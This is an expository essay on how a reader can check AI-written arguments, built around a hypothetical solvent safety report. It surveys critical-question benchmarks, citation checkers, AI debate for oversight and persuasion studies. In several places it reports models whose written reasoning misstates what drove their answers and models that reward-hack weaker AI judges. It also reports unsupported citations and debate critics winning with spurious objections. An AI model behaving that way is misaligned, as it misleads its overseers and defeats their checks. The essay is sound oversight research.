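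Some of the mistakes were basic. In one passage, Hillary Clinton defends her record on a trade agreement without naming it, and many systems made up the missing information. In another, a debate moderator accuses Donald Trump of lying for years. Many systems addressed questions to Trump that supported the accusation, when they should have questioned the moderator.

Questions the winning team wrote from schemes were more often useful but also more alike, a drawback other teams noticed too. The winners therefore used the schemes for only half of their questions.

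Choosing useful questions turned out to be harder than writing them. Favero and colleagues had one small model write eight questions and a second small model pick three. Of the second model's picks, 59.3% were useful, compared with 55.9% when three were picked at random. A selector that already knew which questions were labelled useful would have reached 93.5%, so the first model had nearly always written three useful questions. An officer using such a system should read all eight questions and choose for herself.

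Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) found the same weakness while building the data set for *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*. Models that labelled questions without seeing the references barely agreed with people, scoring at most 0.1 on the scale where the annotators reached 0.54. Giving the models examples or training them for the task made little difference. The paper also reports how well eleven models wrote questions. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote useful questions 56.65% of the time on average, and many of its questions followed the template "What evidence supports the claim that …?"

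All of these models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do. The scoring may also hide improvement. The winning system scored only 50.0 before the organisers checked the questions that matched no reference, many of which were useful. HiTZ, the Basque research centre behind the data, runs a public ranking called the *Critical Questions Generation Leaderboard*, which counts unmatched questions as invalid, so a model loses marks there for a good question that is not among the references.

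There are still few results from 2026. *IntelliAsk* (2026) reports an attempt to train a model to ask critical questions about research. Training it to copy example questions didn't help, and leading commercial models were poor at predicting how people would rate a question, so the researchers trained a separate model on human ratings. *CRITICS* (Agerri, Aldabe and colleagues, 2026), a plan for a project on science teaching, still calls the automatic writing of critical questions "largely unexplored" and describes using models to evaluate such questions as an open problem.

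A system could score 100% in the competition and still miss the mix-up over names in Rao's case. "What evidence does Rao have?", "Do other toxicologists agree?" and "Who pays Rao?" would all count as useful, and the competition measured how many questions were useful, not whether they covered the argument's real faults. An annotator might even have called "Is there another solvent with a similar name?" invalid, since the report mentions no other solvent. Henselmans and colleagues also told their question-writer not to introduce facts absent from the dilemma. Both rules are sensible precautions against models that make things up, but they discourage questions that would reveal the mix-up.

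### The Rao report without an author

Suppose an AI system wrote the report and nobody can answer questions on its behalf. The passage is slightly fuller than before: "Solvent X is safe for factory workers at 5 parts per million. Dr Rao, a toxicologist who specialises in solvents, exposed rats to it for two years and found no harm at that level. An independent review recommends the same limit." The officer can ask Walton's six questions about this text, along with the one missing from his list.

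| Question | What she can tell from the report | What she needs other information for |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | It calls Rao a toxicologist | Whether Rao exists and has done respected work |
| Field | It says that Rao specialises in solvents | Whether Rao's publications are about solvents |
| Opinion | Rao found no harm in rats, but the conclusion is about workers | What Rao wrote, and whether Rao drew any conclusion about people |
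| Trustworthiness | It doesn't mention who paid for the study | Who pays Rao, and whether Rao has withdrawn any work |
| Consistency | It cites one review that agrees and nobody who disagrees | Whether Dr Lee or others disagree, and whether the review used Rao's data |
| Backup evidence | It cites a two-year study on rats | Whether the study took place and found what the report claims |
| Which chemical? | It uses one name throughout | Which chemical the first page of the study names |

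The officer can find one real fault from the text alone, which is that the report moves from rats to workers without giving any reason to think that a level harmless to rats is harmless to people. She doesn't need a toxicologist to notice this, and a model playing the critic could notice it too. She can also see that the report doesn't mention funding or disagreement, so she knows to look into both. On everything else, she has only the report's assertions. For a similar argument, in which a Dr Smith says that nobody needs sunscreen in May, Calvo Figueras and Agerri suggest the helpful extra question of whether anyone can check the expert's words. So far the officer can't check Rao's, because the passage about Rao gives no title, date or journal.

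Counting answered questions would give the report too much credit. One component of the score in *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, is the number of critical questions answered divided by the number that apply. The Rao passage offers some answer to all of Walton's six questions except the one about trustworthiness. If the AI system added "Rao has no conflicts of interest", the count would rise from five to six even if the sentence were false. *TRACE* also uses formal checks where a question allows one, but most of Walton's questions have no such check yet, so the answer has to be accepted without one.

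The officer might instead give the report to an AI model and ask which chemical Rao tested. If the model can't open the study, it will probably reply "solvent X", because the report says so. However well phrased, this reply just repeats the premise she was asking about. A model can catch the mistake only if it has access to the study, and then it should be able to show her the page.

In the Carneades model, the report's author would have to produce Rao's evidence on request. Here there is no author to ask, so the burden falls on whoever wants to rely on the report, in this case the factory. If nobody there is willing to find and read the rat study, the argument fails as soon as the officer asks what Rao's opinion is based on.

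## Checking an AI system's premises, steps and sources

Suppose the factory gives the safety officer a week and access to a good library. She still can't question anyone about the AI-written report on solvent X, but on the epistemic account she doesn't have to, because she can examine the premises, the evidence and the link between them herself. She has to write out the argument with its unstated premises, compare each premise with its source, check each step, and then look for information that would defeat the conclusion. Software can help with all of these tasks, and researchers have measured how often some of these tools make mistakes.

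### Writing out the argument

The officer might reconstruct the passage about Dr Rao like this:

1. Rao, a toxicologist who specialises in solvents, exposed rats to solvent X at 5 parts per million for two years and found no harm.
2. An independent review recommends the same limit.
3. (Unstated) A level that does rats no harm over two years is usually harmless to people.
4. (Unstated) Nothing about these workers, such as existing illness or very long shifts, makes them an exception.
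5. So solvent X is probably safe for factory workers at 5 parts per million.

The report contains only the first two premises. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes software called GAAR that supplies missing premises automatically. An AI model looks for fallacies, writes the argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, and translates the list into formal logic. A solver, a program that calculates whether premises entail a conclusion, then tests the list and deletes any premise that no proof needs. The model translates the rest back into English and judges whether it is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If it isn't, the model tries again.

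In one example, someone argues that society should allow abortion because it allows contraception, which also prevents a potential human being from developing. They add that the morning-after pill makes the two practices even more alike. GAAR's first attempt relied on a premise about any two practices that prevent such development. The judging step rejected this attempt because the premise would also cover celibacy, which the person making the argument clearly didn't have in mind. The second attempt limited the premise to contraception and abortion, and passed.

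Ryu and colleagues ran GAAR on 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspaper columns, AI models and other sources. The average reconstruction had about eight premises, about 41% of them unstated in the original. A human expert checked 209 of the translations into logic and found 207 correct. The expert also agreed with 89.5% of the model's decisions about which of two reconstructions was more faithful to the original. Neither figure measures how often a finished reconstruction misrepresents its argument, since the better of two reconstructions may still be wrong.

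GAAR's other limitation is specific to defeasible arguments. It makes them valid by adding a premise of the form "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". Any argument with such a premise passes the solver's check, including the managers' argument that a vapour nobody can smell must be harmless. The officer still has to decide whether to believe the added premise, and in most cases she should believe only a weaker version containing "usually" or "probably".

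Deleting premises that a proof doesn't need can also remove support for the conclusion. In the abortion example, the solver dropped the premise about the morning-after pill because the proof worked without it, and the judging step still rated the result complete. If GAAR linked Rao's study directly to the conclusion, it could drop the independent review in the same way. But a second source that agrees with Rao makes the conclusion more probable, so the officer should keep the review on her list.

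### Comparing claims with their sources

Next, the officer looks up the sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions that people often treat as one: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the intended use. Rao's study might exist and report exactly what the AI system claims, but still be too weak to justify an exposure limit.

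AI systems are much better at citing relevant pages than at citing pages that support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Elias Lumer (not the philosopher Christoph Lumer) and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports with linked sources on 130 research questions. Software paired each claim with its citation and fetched the page, and an AI judge then assessed whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Newer models may do better.

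Letting a model search for longer made its citations less accurate. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a reader who only opened the links would not have noticed the problem.

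These figures depend on the judge, and several of the same researchers later measured how often such judges are wrong. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a long report on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. One claim, for example, was that a Taylor series is a finite sum, with a citation to a calculus textbook that describes it as infinite. Eight AI models judged 624 claim-citation pairs, and the researchers compared their verdicts with human-reviewed labels.

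The judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest planted errors, such as crediting a discovery to the wrong person, and nearly all claims that stated the opposite of the truth. But they also rejected many claims that the sources supported, from 18% for the most lenient judge to 47% for the strictest.

The officer can work out what this means for her. Suppose a report has 100 citations, 60 of which support their claims, and that her checker wrongly rejects 30% of the good ones and accepts 10% of the bad ones:

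| | Source supports the claim | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 42 | 4 |
| Checker rejects | 18 | 36 |

Of the 46 citations the checker accepts, 42 are good (about 91%), but a third of its 54 rejections are mistakes. So she should open the source herself whenever the checker rejects a claim, and when it accepts a claim that the conclusion depends on, such as the one about Rao's rats.

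The same error rates would make the models in the earlier study look worse than they are. If the judge used by Onweller and colleagues wrongly rejected 30% of supported claims and accepted 10% of unsupported ones, a measured score of 54% would correspond to a true score of about 73%. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate it but don't give its error rate, so the size of the correction is a guess. Leung and colleagues tested only one report, and planted errors may be easier to spot than those models make on their own.

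How often automatic checkers agree with people varies widely by task. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), a checker for medical answers agreed with a consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic check matched human labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish a work that doesn't exist from one missing from its databases. So if an automatic search fails to find Rao's study, the officer should ask a librarian before concluding that the AI system invented it.

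The legal checker in *GANDR* (2026) gave exactly the same verdict as two law-trained annotators in 45.8% of cases, although it often agreed with them that a claim lacked support and differed only on what was wrong. The checker first split each answer into separate claims, and the annotators saw only those claims, so they couldn't detect any that the software had left out. This is a good reason for the officer to compare her list of premises with the original text.

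### Checking the steps

The Rao passage is short, but a full report might contain dozens of steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that treats each sentence of an AI system's reasoning as a step and uses a model to identify which earlier steps each step depends on. A reader can use the resulting tree to trace which conclusions a mistake would affect. The tool checks factual claims against documents it retrieves and translates logical steps into a form that a solver can test.

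Suppose the report says that workers spend half of each shift in air containing 8 parts per million of solvent X and the other half in air containing 2, so their average exposure is 5 and the shift is safe. A solver can confirm the average but not the conclusion that the shift is safe. Rao's rats may have breathed a steady 5 parts per million, and four hours at 8 might harm a worker even if a steady 5 would not. To judge the step from the average to safety, the officer has to find out whether the damage depends on average or peak exposure.

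The solver's result also depends on how accurate the translation is. Similar translations in GAAR had an error rate of about 1%, but they started from neat lists of premises, and ordinary prose may be harder to translate.

Where a solver can't help, people usually use another AI model to do the checking. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) cites two sets of tests in which even strong checkers had difficulty finding the first mistake in a piece of reasoning. It also cites evidence that models correct themselves poorly without outside feedback, so asking the system that wrote the report to check it again is unlikely to be enough.

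Missing steps are especially hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in reasoning about images and asked six models to find them. All six, like the human participants, had the most trouble with omissions. A model's answers about omissions were also unstable when it was asked the same question five times. If the report leaves out how the rats' exposure varied, none of its sentences is false, and the officer will notice the gap only if she asks what the inference from rats to workers requires.

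### What a formal proof settles

Mathematicians can check deductive steps more rigorously by writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

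A reader of a theorem with a Lean proof has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript, but doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof. If the statement is right and Lean accepts the proof, no later discovery about the model will undermine the theorem. Without a Lean proof, a reader has only defeasible reasons to believe the result until mathematicians have checked the manuscript, such as the model's past record and how plausible the proof looks.

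The officer could formalise the Rao argument too, with a premise that any level harmless to rats is harmless to people. Lean would accept the proof, which would stay valid even if a study later found liver damage in workers exposed to 5 parts per million. She would still need toxicology to decide whether to believe that premise, as with GAAR's added premises.

She could instead prove a statement about probability, for example, that the level is 82% likely to be safe given certain figures for how often toxicologists are right. Lean can check the calculation, but not the figures or whether she has left out something she knows.

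### Looking for what the report left out

Suppose every citation in the report is accurate and every step is reasonable. The level may still be unsafe, because a study the report doesn't mention found liver damage. An officer who checks each line of the report only against the sources it cites can't tell whether there is better information in her own files or elsewhere.

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) audited AI search engines and research agents and found that they often gave one-sided answers to debated questions. The research agents were less overconfident than the search engines but were still highly one-sided.

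The officer can use her list of premises to decide what to search for. She checks whether Rao's study has been retracted or corrected and who funded it. To test the step from rats to people, she looks for cases in which workers fell ill at levels that rats tolerated. To test the conclusion, she looks for any study of harm at or below 5 parts per million and for the limits other countries have set. If she searches by the chemical's registry number as well as its name, she may discover that Rao tested a different solvent with a similar name.

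How much she learns from finding nothing depends on how good the search was. Suppose she starts by thinking there is a 30% chance that somebody has published a study showing harm at this level. If her search would find such a study 80% of the time, then the chance that one exists after she finds nothing is:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.06 / 0.76 ≈ 0.08

A quick search that would find the study only 20% of the time leaves the chance that it exists at about 26%, hardly lower than before. No search brings that chance to zero, so a reader learns little from "we found no evidence of harm" unless the author explains where she looked. An AI system can help her search more widely, but she should read what it finds instead of relying on its summary, given what happened to citations after many searches.

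She can stop when further searching is unlikely to change the decision, even though an undiscovered study may still be sitting in an archive.

### The TRACE record

*TRACE*, a proposal from July 2026, sets out a standard record that would let a colleague check an officer's results. The record contains the claim and its type, the premises and evidence, the objections and their outcomes, the verdict, and any evidence that is still missing. An AI agent would have to write such a record before it stored a memory or acted on a plan.

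Critical questions do the first round of testing, and formal tests then decide the points they cover.

The main example is an argument that schools should fund music lessons to improve mathematics scores, because pupils who take music lessons score higher. The critical questions for inferring a cause from a correlation are whether something else could explain both the lessons and the scores, and whether the cause could run the other way. For instance, richer families may pay for both music lessons and better schooling. A formal test from the study of causation then determines whether the available data and stated assumptions are enough to calculate the effect of giving pupils lessons. They are not, because the data leave out family income.

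The record therefore contains three verdicts. The claim that music pupils score higher is provisionally accepted, if the data support it. Judgement on whether lessons raise scores is deferred, and the record lists the evidence needed to settle it, such as a trial that assigns lessons at random. The recommendation to schools is rejected as stated, because it depended on the unproven effect and left out alternatives such as mathematics tutoring.

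For the Rao report, the separate verdicts would let the officer accept that the rats were unharmed, defer judgement on workers until she finds data on people, and decline to adopt the limit in the meantime. *TRACE* also forbids overwriting old records, so if Rao later withdrew the study, the officer's colleagues could see both her new verdict and what she had reasonably believed before.

But most critical questions still lack a formal test, so her record would rest largely on the answers to them. The tests also check only whether the entries in a record fit together, and *TRACE* acknowledges that a writer who invents evidence can pass every one of them. If an AI system entered a rat study that doesn't exist, the record would look the same as an honest one until somebody tried to find the study.

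*TRACE* reports no performance results. It plans to compare two agents that are identical except that one must write records before storing memories, and it states in advance that the design will have failed if that agent doesn't make fewer mistakes. Until someone runs the comparison, the proposal is best read as a careful list of what a checker should record.

### Did the written argument produce the answer?

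So far the officer has asked whether the written argument is good. She might also ask whether the system arrived at 5 parts per million because of that argument. The prompt may have mentioned that the managers hoped for that figure, and the system may have started from it and then generated an argument to support it.

Several studies suggest that this can happen. According to *TRACE*'s summary of them, Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models' written reasoning can misreport what drove their answers. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues found that models may give the same answer after researchers cut short or corrupt that reasoning. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that when reasoning models used a hint, they mentioned it less than half the time.

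Citations can mislead in a similar way. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that retrieves documents before it answers. They found that attaching a citation to a statement is separable from drawing the statement from the cited passage. The report could therefore cite Rao for something the system took from elsewhere.

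The officer can't tell from the text alone whether the system's goal was to please the managers. A developer with full access to a model can examine the computation behind each step, as in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025). But that paper's method was built to find signs that a step is wrong, not to identify a system's goals, and its data came from logic and arithmetic problems.

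When the officer can check the evidence herself, how the system actually reached its answer doesn't affect whether the argument is adequate. If she has read Rao's study, found human data that agree with it and searched well for studies showing harm, her reasons for accepting the limit are equally good whether the system reasoned its way to 5 parts per million or copied the figure from the prompt. Biro and Siegel say the same of a careless human author who happens to write a good argument.

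The cause does matter when she has to take the system's word for something. If the report says "I read the full study and found no sign of harm", and she can't get the study, her reason for believing this is that the system reports such things reliably. Evidence that the system was arguing towards a figure it had already chosen would undercut that reason, much as a payment from the maker undercuts Rao's verdict.

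How the system selected the evidence also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine in ten studies of a safe solvent find no harm, and that three in ten studies of an unsafe one also find none. The officer starts with a probability of 0.5 that the solvent is safe. If the system shows her one study picked at random, and it found no harm, that probability rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If the system searched for a study that found no harm, and would have found one whether or not the solvent was safe, the probability stays at 0.5. The study and its description could be the same whichever way the system selected it. If she reads all the studies herself, it no longer matters how the system chose the one it showed her.

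Outside these two situations, what produced the answer affects only how far the factory should trust the system in future. If the prompt had mentioned 50 parts per million, the system might have written an equally fluent argument for that limit. The factory would then have good reason to check the next limit the system sets, even if the officer has confirmed that this one is safe.

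## Is surviving criticism a sign of truth?

Surviving questioning may be good evidence that an argument is adequate, even if questioning doesn't make it adequate, much as a smoke alarm's silence is evidence that nothing is burning. A safety officer with no time to check Dr Rao's study could then rely on the report having survived a good critic's questions. The strength of this evidence depends on how often bad arguments survive the same critic.

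### What a critic's approval is worth

Call an argument faulty if somebody could find an undefeated defeater for it, and good otherwise. Bayes's theorem then gives:

odds that a surviving argument is good = odds before questioning × (share of good arguments that survive ÷ share of faulty arguments that survive)

If good and faulty arguments survive criticism equally often, survival is no evidence that an argument is good, no matter how many questions the critic asked. The table gives invented figures for a case in which the officer has 200 AI-written reports, 100 with good arguments and 100 with faulty ones.

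| Who questions the reports | Good arguments that survive | Faulty arguments that survive | Probability that a survivor is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong critic | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| A weak critic | 90 | 75 | 55% |
| The strong critic, then an equally strong one who makes independent mistakes | 81 | 1 | 99% |
| The strong critic, then an equally strong one with mostly the same blind spots | 85 | 8 | 91% |

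The weak critic's approval barely changes the officer's initial 50% estimate that an argument is good. Its rejection is more informative, since only 10 of the 35 arguments it rejects are good, which lowers the probability to 29%.

The two possible second critics are equally good on their own. The independent one removes nearly all of the 10 faulty arguments that the first critic missed. The one that shares the first critic's blind spots misses 8 of the 10, so consulting it gains the officer only about one percentage point.

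The result also depends on how many reports were good to begin with. If only 20 of the 200 were good, the strong critic would pass 18 good reports and 18 faulty ones, so a report that survived would have a 50% chance of being good.

Botting and Lumer disagreed about whether discussion leads to the truth, but neither measured how often it does. Psychologists and AI researchers have since measured something close to this, usually by counting true conclusions rather than good arguments, because true conclusions are easier to score.

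### Groups that reason better than their members

The best-known experiments use a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. In the standard version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but the 4 can't break the rule, whatever letter is on its other side.

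Only about 9% of people solve the puzzle alone. In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil had students discuss it in groups of five or six, and 75% of the groups solved it. If each member has a 9% chance of solving the puzzle alone, only about 40% of such groups would include anyone who could. Some groups must therefore have worked out the answer together, presumably because the argument for turning over the 4 fails as soon as somebody asks what the card could show.

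Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, use results like this to argue that the function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments meant to persuade, which would explain why people who reason alone often do badly. In a later review, Mercier adds that people evaluate arguments better than they produce them. Groups whose members disagree more spend more of their time evaluating arguments and reach better outcomes.

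Reasoning could have evolved for arguing and still work by detecting faults that arguments already had, so this theory doesn't establish the dialogical view, though dialogical theorists might welcome it. Mercier himself says that research on reasoning is moving towards judging everyday arguments by standards such as Bayesian probability, which is close to Lumer's approach.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from people giving each other reasons. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* reports experiments that replaced group discussion of Wason's puzzle with auctions in which participants had conflicting interests. People learned as much from the auctions as from ordinary group work. The researchers attribute this to pooled information and feedback from the payoffs, and a critic need not supply either.

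Wason's puzzle has an answer that one person can demonstrate to another in a minute, which is rarely true of exposure limits. Discussion can also make reasoning worse, and Moshman accepts that a group can be less rational than its members, depending on its size and circumstances. On Mercier and Sperber's theory, this should happen when everyone starts with the same opinion, because each member then produces arguments for it and nobody has a motive to criticise them. The managers who agreed that a vapour must be harmless if nobody can smell it were such a group.

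### When AI debate helps a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that true answers would survive more often than false ones. The first experiments with language models gave mixed results. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge could see everything, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

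More recent studies have tested people who start out with false beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while advice from a single system arguing for one answer lowered it by 1.3%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar test on ten less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, for instance that no supersonic aircraft had ever existed. They chose between two more specific statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Participants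 who heard from only one side went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The increase is large, but guessing would have scored 50%. A single reader chose the true statement about 58% of the time, so if the officer knew only that one side had won such a debate, she should be about 58% sure that it was right. More confident judgements were more reliable. About three quarters of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct, but they made up only 28% of all judgements.

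Combining readers' separate opinions also helped. When small groups' answers were decided by votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy in other groups, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% after members read the debate and then talked about it for three to ten minutes. Unlike the students with Wason's cards, they had no way to demonstrate the right answer to one another.

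Debate helped AI judges much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and most others changed little.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines why debate helps some AI judges and not others. In the experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared this with a version in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

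The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. Under the main instructions, the judges in those pairs gained about 14 to 16 points on a 0-to-100 score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, mostly because they got better at recognizing wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the pairs where it didn't help, judges checked much less once they had the critic's opinion to read, and treated that opinion as testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits Lumer's complaint that critics often ask for assurances about things they should look up.

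Elasky and colleagues also removed the replies, so that the judges saw only the solution and one independent criticism, and the judges did just as well. An officer who can't arrange a long exchange with the report's author may therefore lose little, at least when she can check the criticism herself.

Criticism can also be cooperative. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative procedure, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A weak judge may find it easier to follow a shared conclusion than to choose between two clever opponents. But the cooperative procedure depends more on the advisers being right when they agree.

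### Arguments written to pass

So far, the critic has tested each argument once, but an AI system can try many times. Suppose a faulty argument has a 10% chance of getting past the strong critic, and the system writes ten versions whose chances are independent. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Nearly every good argument will also get through in ten attempts, so about 100 good reports and 65 faulty ones will survive out of the 200. The probability that a survivor is good falls from 90% to about 61%, although the critic is as strong as before.

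Training can have the same effect on a larger scale. Developers often reward a model when an AI judge approves its answers, and the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a behavior called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as its judge, and used an answer key only to measure the results.

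Without a critic, the judge approved more and more of the model's answers while the share of correct answers fell, so approval became a worse sign of truth during training. When the same model also learned to play a critic, which was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution, the judge stayed about as reliable as it had been at the start. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%.

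In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain its objections. When a critic can defeat good and bad solutions alike, its objections don't show which solutions are good. Kenton and colleagues describe similar experiments by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections, even as the solver's accuracy rose.

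Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which criticisms written by trained models helped human evaluators find flaws in summaries and code. The models sometimes invented problems, so the evaluators still had to check the criticisms.

### Critics with the same blind spots

Anyone who uses one AI model to criticise another needs to know how often the two make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models and found that two models often agree even when both are wrong. The more accurate models, which people would choose as critics, agreed more on their errors.

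Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for predictions on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Yet at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions.

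These studies compared answers, but a model might notice a mistake in someone else's argument even if it would have made the same mistake itself. Students evidently do this with Wason's cards. If AI models could do it too, the one model that knew the law might convince the other fourteen.

An experiment by Carro and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that surviving criticism is a sign of truth. They instructed some AI judges to hold a true general belief and the others a false one, showed them a debate, and let them discuss it. In panels of seven copies of the same model, minority judges with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while minority judges with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time, so discussion spread errors. Requiring panels of three copies of one model to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

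Mixed panels, which combined different models and assigned personalities, did better. Their minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment is artificial because it used instructions to believe something false, but it suggests that several copies of one model are a poor substitute for several critics.

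A shared mistake may also be harder to expose in a debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they believe, and takes this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the questions were subjective, so the experiment compared the models' arguments with their beliefs, not with the truth. If two models both wrongly believe that Rao tested solvent X, the one defending that claim has an advantage because it believes what it is arguing and its opponent doesn't.

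### Does a skilled arguer's survival mean less?

A persuasive author can get more arguments past a critic, both faulty ones and good ones that a clumsy author would have failed to defend. Suppose that half of each author's arguments are good. If 60% of the clumsy author's good arguments and 10% of the faulty ones survive, a surviving argument has an 86% chance of being good. If the persuasive author's figures are 95% and 40%, that chance is 70%. Failure is stronger evidence of a fault when the author is persuasive, since only about 8% of that author's failed arguments are good, compared with 31% of the clumsy author's.

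Experiments can partly answer whether AI systems are skilled arguers in this sense. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text message, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid time to research the issues. The debaters shifted opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and the AI systems shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

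The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems lost their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

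True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. The AI systems' advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about an issue, but it didn't disappear.

Nobody had asked the people in these conversations to look for faults, so the experiment doesn't show how often an AI system's bad arguments survive a careful critic. It does show that an ordinary reader's feeling of being convinced is weak evidence of truth, since false claims produce that feeling about as well as true ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that connects persuasion with accuracy more directly. Judges who heard from a single AI adviser agreed with it more often as the adviser became more capable, and their accuracy fell, because the researchers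 had told the adviser to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Skill in arguing matters less when the critic checks the sources. A critic who looks up which chemical Rao's study names will find the same answer however well the report is written. A long report can still survive her criticism because it contains more claims than she has time to check, so she may reasonably ask for a short one that rests on a few claims.

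### What two expert critics noticed

Specialists reviewing a finished text should be like the strong critics in the invented example. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two research papers that were not yet public. They gave the central question of each paper to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on model use. One of each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's write-up on the same question as if for a leading conference. Both reviewers rejected the write-up they read, one scoring it 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

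Viet Nguyen reviewed a paper about detecting when a certain kind of model has become unreliable because its data have changed. The agent had tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Nguyen called this "proof by example". He also noted that two earlier papers had already described the agent's proposed test, and that the test performed much worse on real data than on artificial data.

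David Africa reviewed a paper about controlling an AI model's personality traits. The agent had trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait by counting words typical of it. Africa pointed out that this may be circular, since a model could pick up the vocabulary without changing much else. He also objected that the agent had chosen its five main traits by hand, and that the results did not hold up when it tried ten.

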